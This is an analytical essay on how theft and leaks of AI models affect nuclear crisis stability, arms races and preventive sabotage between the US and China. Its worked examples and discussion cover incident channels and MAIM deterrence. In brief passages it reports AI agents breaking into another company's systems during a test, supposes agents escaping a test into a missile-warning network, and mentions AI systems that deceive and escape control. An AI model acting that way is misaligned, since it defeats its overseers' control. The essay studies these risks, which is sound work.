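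Horowitz adds that some countries use the same command systems for nuclear and conventional forces. A hacker who only wanted to slow down an army could therefore seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. If the model used in the hack had leaked to several countries, the victim might also blame the wrong country.

The closest thing to a real test is the leak of EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency developed for hacking Windows computers. When the agency learned that it had lost the tool, it reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. An anonymous group published the tool in April. In May an attack called WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used it to infect more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The leak armed a weaker country and also led Microsoft to fix the software, but many computers still lacked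 the fix two months after its release. A stolen AI model could similarly help its new owner find weaknesses in its own command system as well as in its rival's. Each side can inspect its own code but usually not the other's, which should favour defence in the long run. But armed forces rarely replace important software within 13 days, which is how long the Cuban missile crisis lasted.

### Less time to decide

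AI might also push governments towards a first strike without threatening their nuclear weapons directly. If it makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing so quickly that they have no time to consider a response. Horowitz thinks this could tempt them to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, or to let local commanders decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for a similar reason. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders.

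Automated warnings make this more dangerous. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on any given day might also be one in a thousand. An alarm would then have about a 50 percent chance of being real. Two governments with exposed forces, whose threshold for striking is 20 percent, would strike, while two with hidden forces, whose threshold is 95 percent, would wait. An officer who took "99 percent" to be the chance of a real attack might recommend striking in either case.

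People do make mistakes of this sort. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it didn't point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were fully reliable. By contrast, when a Soviet warning system showed an American missile attack in 1983, the officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction.

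Horowitz expects this risk to be greatest soon after a technology arrives, when people trust it too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, and eventually their trust matches its real quality. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI are especially likely to be overconfident in it. A state that steals a model lacks its developers' years of experience with how it fails, so it may trust the model too much, as new users do, even if the model is mature.

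There are also reasons to think a leaked model could make a crisis safer. Armed forces dislike losing control of their weapons, and the American government said in 2022 that a human would stay involved in every action critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. A country behind in AI that acquired an equally fast system might worry less about a sudden conventional defeat, and so feel less need to keep its nuclear weapons ready for instant use. Well-tested software for recognizing false alarms is one of the few things whose leak would make almost everyone safer. But armies mostly want AI for speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thinks that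 without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

### Using a lead before it leaks

A government that expects its model to leak may feel that it has to use the model soon. In the earlier formula, a government that counts continued peace as a loss of *w* has a threshold of (*a* − *w*)/(*b* − *w*). Suppose the leader can disarm the laggard, with *a* at 20 and *b* at 100. A leak would expose the leader's own forces, which the leader counts as a loss of 25. If the leader sees a 60 percent chance that the model will soon leak, *w* is 15 (60 percent of 25), and its threshold falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

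If *a* were 95, the same expectation would lower the threshold only from 95 to 94 percent. A lead in AI therefore pressures a government to strike only if the lead lets it disarm its rival. A six-month lead in writing software or predicting the weather creates no such pressure, however soon the model might leak.

Fear of a future theft encourages a leader to hurry, but a leader that suspects its model has already been stolen may hold back because it has reason to doubt that its attack would work. Suppose the leader sees an even chance that the laggard has stolen the model and used it to hide its forces. The leader's expected loss from striking is then halfway between 20 and 95, and its threshold rises to about 58 percent.

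Hacking tools may create the strongest pressure to act early, because they can stop working without warning when the other side updates its software. Their owners usually keep them secret for as long as they can, and avoid using them because use can reveal them. An expected leak removes this reason to wait. But a government can instead get the weakness repaired, as the National Security Agency did with EternalBlue. It has more reason to do so if it depends on the same software as its rival.

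The early Cold War is good evidence that political leaders don't automatically use a temporary military lead. The United States knew after 1945 that its nuclear monopoly was temporary, and some prominent Americans wanted it to attack the Soviet Union while it could. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he publicly advocated such an attack. No American president took the advice. But the United States had too few bombs in the first years to be sure of winning quickly, and it never faced the hardest case, in which a government in a severe crisis believes it can disarm its enemy this month but not next month.

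### When the fear is mistaken

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that worries about a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states "quick on the trigger". Even if Fearon is right that no AI will ever disarm a major nuclear power, a government that doesn't believe him might still attack.

Leaks make such mistakes easier. A victim may know that someone copied its model without knowing who has the copy or what they have done with it. Suppose that a government would put the chance of an attack at 40 percent if its rival had the model and at 10 percent if the rival didn't. If it thinks the rival is as likely to have the model as not, it puts the chance at 25 percent. It will then strike if its threshold is 20 percent, even though the rival may not have the model, but it won't strike if its threshold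 is 95 percent. Hidden forces therefore also protect a country from its rival's mistakes about espionage, if the rival knows the forces are hidden.

A secret theft can cause the opposite mistake, in which the leader is too confident. Suppose the leader thinks its model gives it an 80 percent chance of winning a conventional war, but the laggard has a copy and knows the chance is really 50 percent. If each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed prize by fighting, the leader will demand at least 0.7 of the prize and the laggard will concede at most 0.6. This bargain fails even if neither side has a first-strike advantage. Rendall and his co-authors describe a similar danger with secret cyberattacks, which might lead a country to enter a confrontation unaware that its systems are already compromised.

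The laggard could correct the leader's mistake by showing that it has the model, but it would then probably lose its spies' access and face much tighter security. The hopeful view therefore depends on both sides knowing about the leak, which the thief usually has good reason to hide.

### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after talks between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed the plan the next day, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two countries also agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. The first round had already taken place that month as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

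Such a channel could reduce each side's fear of attack without changing any weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Suppose that agents from a Chinese laboratory similarly escaped from a test and entered an American missile-warning network. American officials might put the chance that this was the start of an attack at 30 percent. Suppose also that China would report a real accident 90 percent of the time, but would send a false report to cover an attack only 30 percent of the time. If a report arrived, the chance of an attack would fall to 12.5 percent. A government that would strike if the chance of an attack exceeded 20 percent would therefore wait if it received the report, but strike if it didn't.

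If no report arrives, though, the chance of an attack rises to 75 percent. Silence is alarming once a channel exists, so a channel that nobody answers could be worse than none. This worry is realistic, because China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

The telegraph link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 let the two governments explain what their forces were doing, but it didn't limit how many weapons they built. On 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet government that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to help it. The Soviet Union still went from about a hundred intercontinental missiles in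 1963 to more than a thousand by 1970.

The AI channel doesn't restrain building either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said on 10 November that they aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the competition to continue. Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries' data centres that Chinese companies could rent.

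By early December 2026, the channel was still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks, but neither government seems to have published any results.

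Officials also lack information to share over the channel, which is of little use if either side learns about an accident from the news. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has wide powers over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

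Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This commitment could matter more in a crisis than the channel, because it addresses the danger of decisions made at machine speed. It also goes further than the two countries' November 2024 agreement, which covered only human control over nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

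Ordinary military contacts are further along. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group discussed unsafe encounters between their forces in Shanghai later that month. The two sides were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Horowitz has proposed going further, with an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. It would be modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to stop harassing each other at sea.

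Leaks would make any such arrangement harder to use. A government whose stolen model caused an accident would have to either admit the theft or stay silent when silence would be most alarming.

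## Would leaks weaken the case for attacking a rival's AI programme?

A government that is behind in AI can try to wreck the leader's programme instead of outbuilding it. It might corrupt the data for a training run, cut the power to a data centre or hit the data centre with missiles. If it could steal the finished model, it would have less to gain from such attacks, so leaks might remove one possible cause of war.

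Attacks on a rival's AI programme are usually preventive, so they don't fit neatly under either crisis stability or arms-race stability. A government may sabotage the programme when nobody expects a war, and it does so because it can't build its own AI fast enough.

### When sabotage becomes pre-emptive

Sabotage would be pre-emptive if the rival had finished a model and seemed ready to use it against the attacker's command network. The data centre running the model would then be a military target, much like a bomber with its engines running.

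Each side may also expect the other to sabotage its programme. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes how this fear could grow. Each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it reasons that it had better attack first. The fear grows because each also knows that the other is reasoning in the same way.

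As in Schelling's burglar problem, each government might attack because it fears the other is about to, but wrecking a rival's data centres doesn't stop its missiles or its hackers. Suppose a government would lose 80 units if its rival wrecked its AI programme, and 70 if it struck first, because the rival would probably still hit back at the programme. Striking first then makes sense only if the government thinks the chance of being attacked is above 88 percent. But if the rival's hackers depend on a model that runs in those same data centres, a first strike would weaken the retaliation. The loss from striking first might fall to 30, which would lower the threshold to 38 percent. This spiral of fear is therefore more plausible once AI does most of the hacking.

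Several sources call preventive sabotage pre-emptive, even though a rival that is about to finish a model is not necessarily about to attack anyone. Katzke and Futerman do this, as does TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes Hendrycks and colleagues' case for deterrence by sabotage. *AI deterrence is our best option* (2025), a reply to critics, also refers to pre-emptively sabotaging projects that look like imminent threats.

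### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

The argument for attacking a rival's AI programme begins with the danger that one state's bid for superintelligence poses to all the others. If the state keeps control of its AI, it could dominate them, and if it loses control, they suffer too. The other states therefore threaten to disable the project. They would start with covert operations, such as degrading a training run. If those failed, they would move to open cyberattacks, with missiles as a last resort.

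To know when to act, governments would have to watch each other's chips, computing power and data centres, and the work of leading scientists. They would also need to distinguish a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one used only to answer customers' questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the situation is stable if rivals can sabotage each other's AI projects, because a bid for dominance would predictably fail and so no government would attempt one. They think the great powers are already close to this, since AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and damage. To strengthen this stability, they want rival governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians. They also hope that AI will eventually help verify what each side is doing.

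Arnold points out that MAD relies on retaliating after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on attacking first, before the rival has harmed anyone. MAIM also needs AI programmes to stay vulnerable. Wohlstetter wanted the Air Force to protect its bombers so that nobody would be tempted to attack them, but under MAIM a well-protected data centre is a problem, because rivals cannot stop what goes on inside it. If MAIM worked, it would produce a kind of arms-race stability, which governments would maintain by staying ready to attack each other.

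### Would the threat work?

Within days, three RAND analysts responded with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which assessed MAIM and its implications for policy. Mazarr later proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He objects to great powers enforcing limits on AI by threatening preventive war, and would rely instead on restraint, reassurance and resilience.

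*AI deterrence is our best option* answers that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, superpowers will want to sabotage such a rival whatever anyone recommends, and MAIM only makes their response more orderly. That is a fair reply if the urge to sabotage is as strong as Hendrycks and colleagues believe.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in support of the view that neither China nor the United States is likely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. It also gives the counterexample of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. But President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and their purpose was obvious, whereas a photograph of a data centre doesn't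 show what it is being used to train.

Past cases suggest that sabotage delays a programme but has to be repeated. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked a plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. It was running again within months, and American bombers attacked it in November. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that most past sabotage happened in wartime, and asks whether a government could repeatedly sabotage an AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, is a peacetime case, but Iran had no nuclear weapons and soon replaced the machines.

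David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the same institute, lists such conditions: a clear red line that rivals know about and can monitor, and a state that is both able and willing to carry out its threat. The red line might be training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. This is much harder to observe than a missile test, since a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

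Deterrence can work with a vague red line. Nobody knew exactly what would have made the United States use nuclear weapons over Berlin, and the uncertainty probably made Soviet leaders more careful. But Soviet leaders knew when they were putting pressure on Berlin, whereas a company that trains a somewhat larger model than last year's may not realise it is provoking anyone.

Arnold mainly objects that rivals would see too little of each other's progress. Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress if it comes from better algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast for spies to report in time, or spread over too many laboratories for them to follow. American agencies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack, or they might miss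 a real bid. Arnold thinks MAIM could still work if governments tracked more indicators and agreed on clearer thresholds. That would reduce false alarms but would not help much against an advance that took only days.

Even a government that knew everything about a rival's AI programme might have nothing to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware, and ways of spreading training over many sites, will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary for AI at today's frontier. They also warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, governments could threaten rivals' projects only with missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

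### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways pressure for a preventive attack might lead to war. They conclude that this is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

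In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark lists the four variables in the final RAND version of this study: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think whoever gets there first will stay ahead.

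A plausible explanation for the finding about monopolies is that the state that is behind, although it has more to fear, would have to risk a war based on a forecast of what AGI could do. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might be able to use it to attack with few losses.

Katzke and Futerman focus on the state that is behind. They describe how China or Russia might hope to keep an attack on an American superintelligence project limited by using hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about a race for advanced AI in which players who were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. People take bigger risks in games than in office, so the game is weak evidence of how often governments would do the same.

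The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that the beliefs about superintelligence that motivate a race are true and that governments share them. Burdette and Demelash ask how likely leaders are to hold these beliefs and act on them. Most leaders probably don't hold them at present, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have evidence of it. The probability of war could therefore be low today and much higher after a convincing demonstration of superintelligence.

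Beliefs about first-mover advantage seem to affect what officials recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government during an imaginary AGI crisis. Those who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first wanted a more aggressive response. If participants had expected theft to erase that advantage, they might have wanted a less aggressive one.

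### Stealing instead of destroying

Katzke and Futerman come close to saying that theft prevents war. They argue that rivals may keep up with a superintelligence project if spies can get into it, but may attack it if spies can't. Extreme security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage. Better protection against theft could therefore give a rival both more reason to attack and an easier target.

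Theft can substitute for an attack. Suppose a laggard sees a 30 percent chance that the leader's project will leave it at the leader's mercy, which it counts as a loss of 100. Attacking the leader's data centres would halve that chance, averting an expected loss of 15. If the laggard counts retaliation and the risk of war as a loss of 10, the attack is worthwhile. But if it can instead steal enough to reduce the chance to 10 percent, an attack would avert an expected loss of only 5 and would no longer be worthwhile.

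But discovering a theft could strengthen the leader's case for attacking. Suppose the leader values its monopoly at 40 and thinks the laggard has a 10 percent chance of breaking it soon. An attack that halved this chance would avert an expected loss of 2. If the leader discovered that the laggard had stolen its model, it might put the chance at 60 percent, and an attack that halved it would then avert an expected loss of 12.

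| | Loss averted by attacking if there is no theft | Loss averted by attacking after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard attacks leader | 15 | 5 |
| Leader attacks laggard | 2 | 12 |

If an attack costs 10, the theft removes the laggard's motive to attack and gives the leader one. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies. It also happens in *AI 2027*, where the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent after the theft.

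But the leader's attack may not achieve much, because the laggard can keep copies of the weights on a few disk drives in places the leader doesn't know about. Bombing or hacking the laggard's data centres helps only if the laggard can't run the model elsewhere on a useful scale. If an attack reduced the laggard's chance of breaking the monopoly by only a tenth, it would avert a loss of 2.4, which wouldn't justify a war. The leader also gains no new motive to attack if it never learns of the theft, so secrecy makes an attack less likely here, even though it makes bargaining in a crisis harder.

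Theft discourages quiet sabotage much less. If the penalty for corrupting a training run is only 3, because the victim will probably blame a software fault, the laggard still gains from corrupting one after the theft.

A laggard that expects to copy a new model from the leader every year also has a reason not to wreck the leader's laboratory, because doing so would cut off its own supply. This reason holds only while the laggard is content to follow. If sabotage would stop the leader's work for six months, a laggard seven months behind would still be behind afterwards, even if it worked at the leader's usual pace. A laggard that had just stolen a copy and was two months behind would come out a month ahead, even at half that pace. Theft therefore weakens the defensive reason for sabotage but creates an opportunity to overtake. At today's rate of progress, a month's lead is not worth a war,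 but a government that believed AI was about to start improving itself might disagree.

The case for attacking depends largely on how long political leaders expect a lead in AI to last. Leaks shorten leads, which should reduce the pressure on the side that is behind to attack. But a theft can also close in a day a gap that would otherwise have taken months to close, and rapid changes in the balance between rivals are one of the things that alarm political leaders.

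Reducing what an attack can achieve avoids most of these complications. As Clark reports, the RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with backups, so that no single site is essential. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of concentrating on winning the race. If an attack on the leader would reduce the laggard's danger by only a tenth instead of half, it would avert a loss of 3, which is too little to justify the loss of 10 from attacking. Resilience can therefore remove the reason to attack without any theft, whereas MAIM depends on attacks being effective. However, it leaves the laggard just as frightened as before, so the laggard may build faster or look for a more destructive way to attack.

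### The same access serves both purposes

MAIM depends on espionage, but Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets to get ahead. A government that steals a model can test it and learn whether its fears are justified. This could prevent an attack based on a false alarm, such as the one over China's stockpiled chips. But the tests might also show that the model can do most of an AI researcher's job, and lead officials who had thought superintelligence was science fiction to take it seriously. Testing a stolen model also doesn't show how good its successor will be.

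The same access can also let an intruder do damage. Copying the weights requires only permission to read them and a way to send them out, while corrupting a training run requires permission to make changes. But an intruder who controls an administrator's account usually has both permissions. The Americans and Israelis who reportedly created Stuxnet first planted software that only mapped the Iranian plant's computers.

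A laboratory that discovers an intruder therefore can't be sure what he came for, though where he went may offer a clue. The controls for a data centre's cooling system hold no model weights, so an intruder there probably didn't come to steal them. In February 2024 American agencies reasoned this way about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into the networks of power, water and transport companies. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt those networks, partly because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary espionage. China denied any involvement.

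A long record of theft could make intrusions less alarming, since the victim could put them down to more theft. It would also give saboteurs better cover. The most dangerous time may be just after the victim discovers the intrusion and starts to shut the laggard out. The laggard is then about to lose both its supply of models and its means of sabotage. In the earlier example, the loss it could avert by attacking rises from 5 back to 15, and it may have only hours to use its remaining access.

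During the Cold War, the superpowers came to tolerate some spying. The 1972 arms agreements barred each from interfering with the satellites that the other used to check compliance. Governments could try to agree on something similar for AI, but spying on an AI project can yield a copy of the model, whereas a satellite can only photograph a missile silo. The leading country is unlikely to tolerate inspection that gives a rival its best model, so any such agreement would need a way to show what a project is doing without revealing the model's weights.

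### States that cannot steal

A leak to one rival does little to weaken the others' reasons for attacking. Russia has good spies but few advanced chips, so it could make only limited use of a stolen frontier model. If its leaders feared American superintelligence, sabotage would still be one of the few ways they could affect the outcome. A Chinese copy might reassure them slightly, because the United States would be less able to dominate everyone, but it would also leave them with two stronger neighbours in the Pacific instead of one.

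Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project could avoid a serious risk of war if its rivals believed they had a good enough chance of winning the race. Regular theft could support that belief, but the race would then have to be dangerously close, with almost no time for safety. If the leader later stopped the thefts, the laggard would discover that it was much further behind than it had thought, at a time when the leader's models were more powerful and the laggard's were out of date.

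## Do claims that leaks stabilize AI competition confuse the kinds of stability?

Such claims mostly don't confuse the kinds of stability, because the writers who come closest to calling leaks stabilizing argue only about whether racing is worthwhile. The confusion arises when someone applies their argument to crises, where an "advantage" usually means a gain from striking first instead of a lead in building.

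### What theft does to the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing to AGI using four payoff tables. In each, two states choose whether to race or hold back, and higher numbers are better. The first table gives the view they attribute to supporters of racing, and each later table changes one of the payoffs. The table below combines all four and shows the payoffs for either state.

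| | Both hold back | This state races alone | This state holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the risks of a race added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about whether the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the supporters' view, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Theft is one reason the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3. A state that can't keep its model secret may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, provided the thief is skilled enough to use and improve the model. The other reasons are distillation, sabotage and the risk that the leader loses control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say how much of the fall is due to theft,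 and they admit that none of these considerations is conclusive.

The conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is true only of strict dominance. Once the payoff for racing alone falls to 3, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

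Cooperation changes this, because it raises the value of mutual restraint to 5. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should now hold back when

5p > 3p + (1 − p), or p > 1/3.

If racing alone were still worth 4, p would have to be above 1/2. So doubts about domination do help, because they reduce the amount of trust that restraint requires. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so these thresholds are only illustrations.)

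The tables may even understate the effect of theft. If the loser can steal the winner's model, holding back alone should be worth more than 0. Raising that value to 0.5 would lower the threshold for p from a third to a fifth. But governments respond to the risk of theft they perceive, so a laboratory that convinced officials its models were secure would restore much of the appeal of racing, even if spies had already infiltrated it.

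The tables cover only the choice between building and holding back. Neither state can attack the other, so both could hold back and get 5 each while their bombers sat exposed to a first strike on open airfields. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count missile strikes on data centres among the things that could stop a leader from pulling ahead. That makes sense in an argument about whether racing is worthwhile, but a strike that makes racing less worthwhile could also start a war. The fall from 4 to 3 therefore doesn't show whether the two states are more likely to stay at peace.

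They list preventive war as a separate danger and discuss nuclear instability in its own section, without suggesting that theft would reduce it. They could have claimed slightly more. They think a state has a motive for preventive war when it believes that AGI will bring a decisive advantage, so anything that makes such an advantage less likely should also weaken that motive, at least for the state that is behind.

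### A claim about racing in a paragraph about first strikes

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with Matthew Rendall, uses the argument differently. One paragraph describes fears that a state might suddenly gain a decisive advantage, and that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or stop every incoming warhead. It then gives two reasons for doubt: Fearon's argument about countermeasures, and the view of unnamed "others" that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The paper's next sentence is about fears of a first strike.

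The footnote cites the earlier paper against racing, so these "others" include two of the article's three authors. The cited page argues that theft would make it hard to build up a large enough lead, but it doesn't discuss whether a stolen model would make anyone's submarines safer. The article nevertheless lists this claim about leads among reasons not to fear a disarming strike.

An advantage that is short for an arms race can be very long for a crisis. Suppose that in January the United States learned to find China's mobile missiles with an AI model, and that Chinese spies stole the model in July. Six months might make little difference in a competition that lasts decades. But the Cuban missile crisis lasted about two weeks, and a dozen crises of that length could take place before the theft. Even after the theft, the missiles would be no safer unless China could use its copy of the model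 to hide them.

The same footnote cites an August 2026 interview with Helen Toner by Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. Toner works at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology. CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026), a short notice about the interview, lists its subjects as AI systems that hack, deceive people and coordinate with each other, and doubts about whether companies can control them. The notice doesn't mention espionage. Rendall and his co-authors don't explain what Toner argued either, so their sentence depends on the earlier paper for support.

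It would be unfair to make too much of this one sentence, since the paper attributes the view to other people, says only that espionage "could" have this effect, and immediately warns that even unjustified fears of a first strike would be dangerous. The sentence is also a fairly good reply to the fear at the start of its paragraph, that one state might pull far ahead. It doesn't address the fear about submarines, though a hurried reader could easily think it does.

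### Terrorists before superpowers

Hendrycks and his co-authors rank security against terrorists above security against superpowers in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a summary of their strategy published on LessWrong. A reader might conclude that they don't mind if China steals American models, or would even welcome it.

In a newsletter about their strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues call for developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence. It makes sense to rank a leak to terrorists as worse than a leak to a rival superpower, because their main remedy, the threat of sabotage, works only on an opponent with something to lose. A superpower has data centres that others can wreck, while a terrorist group may have only a stolen file and some rented computers. The two may also want different things from a model. In an interview for Lawfare,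 an American website on law and national security, Hendrycks said that help with biological weapons would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but would interest a superpower less.

The ranking is therefore not a claim about stability. Any stability their strategy offers comes from the threat of sabotage, and *AI deterrence is our best option* says even that stability depends on "the right set of stabilizing measures".

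The two kinds of security are harder to separate than the ranking implies, because even someone who worries only about terrorists has a good reason to keep models from superpowers. Once a superpower has stolen a model, two organizations have to keep it from terrorists. If each has a 5 percent chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the other, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. With three organizations, it is about 14 percent. The thief may also guard its copy less carefully than the developer did, or share it with companies that have poor security.

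Spies also affect the threat of sabotage by telling a government what its rival is building. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical progress inside American projects. It adds that a superintelligence that escaped American control would be as bad for China as one with which the United States dominated China.

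This is a problem for the idea that theft removes the motive to attack. A copy of the model gives China's leaders some reassurance if they fear American domination, but none if they fear an American accident, since owning a copy doesn't stop the original from escaping. Their spies might also be the first outsiders to learn that the Americans were losing control of the original, which would be a strong reason to attack at once.

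### The case for locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner thinks theft would make the competition much more dangerous. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he wanted laboratories to protect their work as carefully as the government protects its most secret weapons, and he thought they were nowhere near doing so. Some have tightened their security since, so his description is out of date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

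He thought stealing the weights of GPT-4 would have done China little good. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, just as it was about to set off very rapid progress. China could then start its own rapid progress, even if it had been far behind the day before. Each country would think that falling a few months behind meant defeat, so neither would stop for safety. With a lead of one to two years, the United States would have time to be careful, for example by spending an extra six months making sure its AI would do what people intended, but a lead of one to two months would be too short for that.

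In 2024 he was more worried about research methods, which laboratories were already developing. By his estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, so two years' worth of secrets would be worth as much to China as about ten times the computing power. He estimated that American limits on chip exports perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs, so a leak of one year's methods would cancel that effect.

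Some people objected that strict security would slow American laboratories too much. Aschenbrenner replied that the country would be better off with 90 percent of its speed and a lead it could keep than with full speed and no lead. But a company that accepted a 10 percent slowdown on its own would lose ground to its competitors, so he wanted all of them to accept it. He also thought only the government had the experience to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

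Aschenbrenner's example comes from the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the same measurement wrong. The German project couldn't check his result against Fermi's, so it gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Some historians think cost had as much to do with this choice as Bothe's error. Even if Aschenbrenner's account is right, it concerns a race during a war that had already begun, so it doesn't show whether secrecy helps prevent war.

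His argument does support a claim about arms-race stability, that a sudden, unexpected theft would make both sides hurry. It doesn't show how they would behave if they had expected theft for years, which is what the forum argument is about. He does supply one awkward piece of evidence on that question, a quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. Andreessen's firm has put a great deal of money into AI companies anyway, though a government with the same belief might act differently.

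His case is weakest on preventive attack. If a lead of a few months is decisive, as he believes, then a secure American lead of two years is what China should fear most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly objects that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. Better security could make the race less frantic while making an attack on the leader more tempting.

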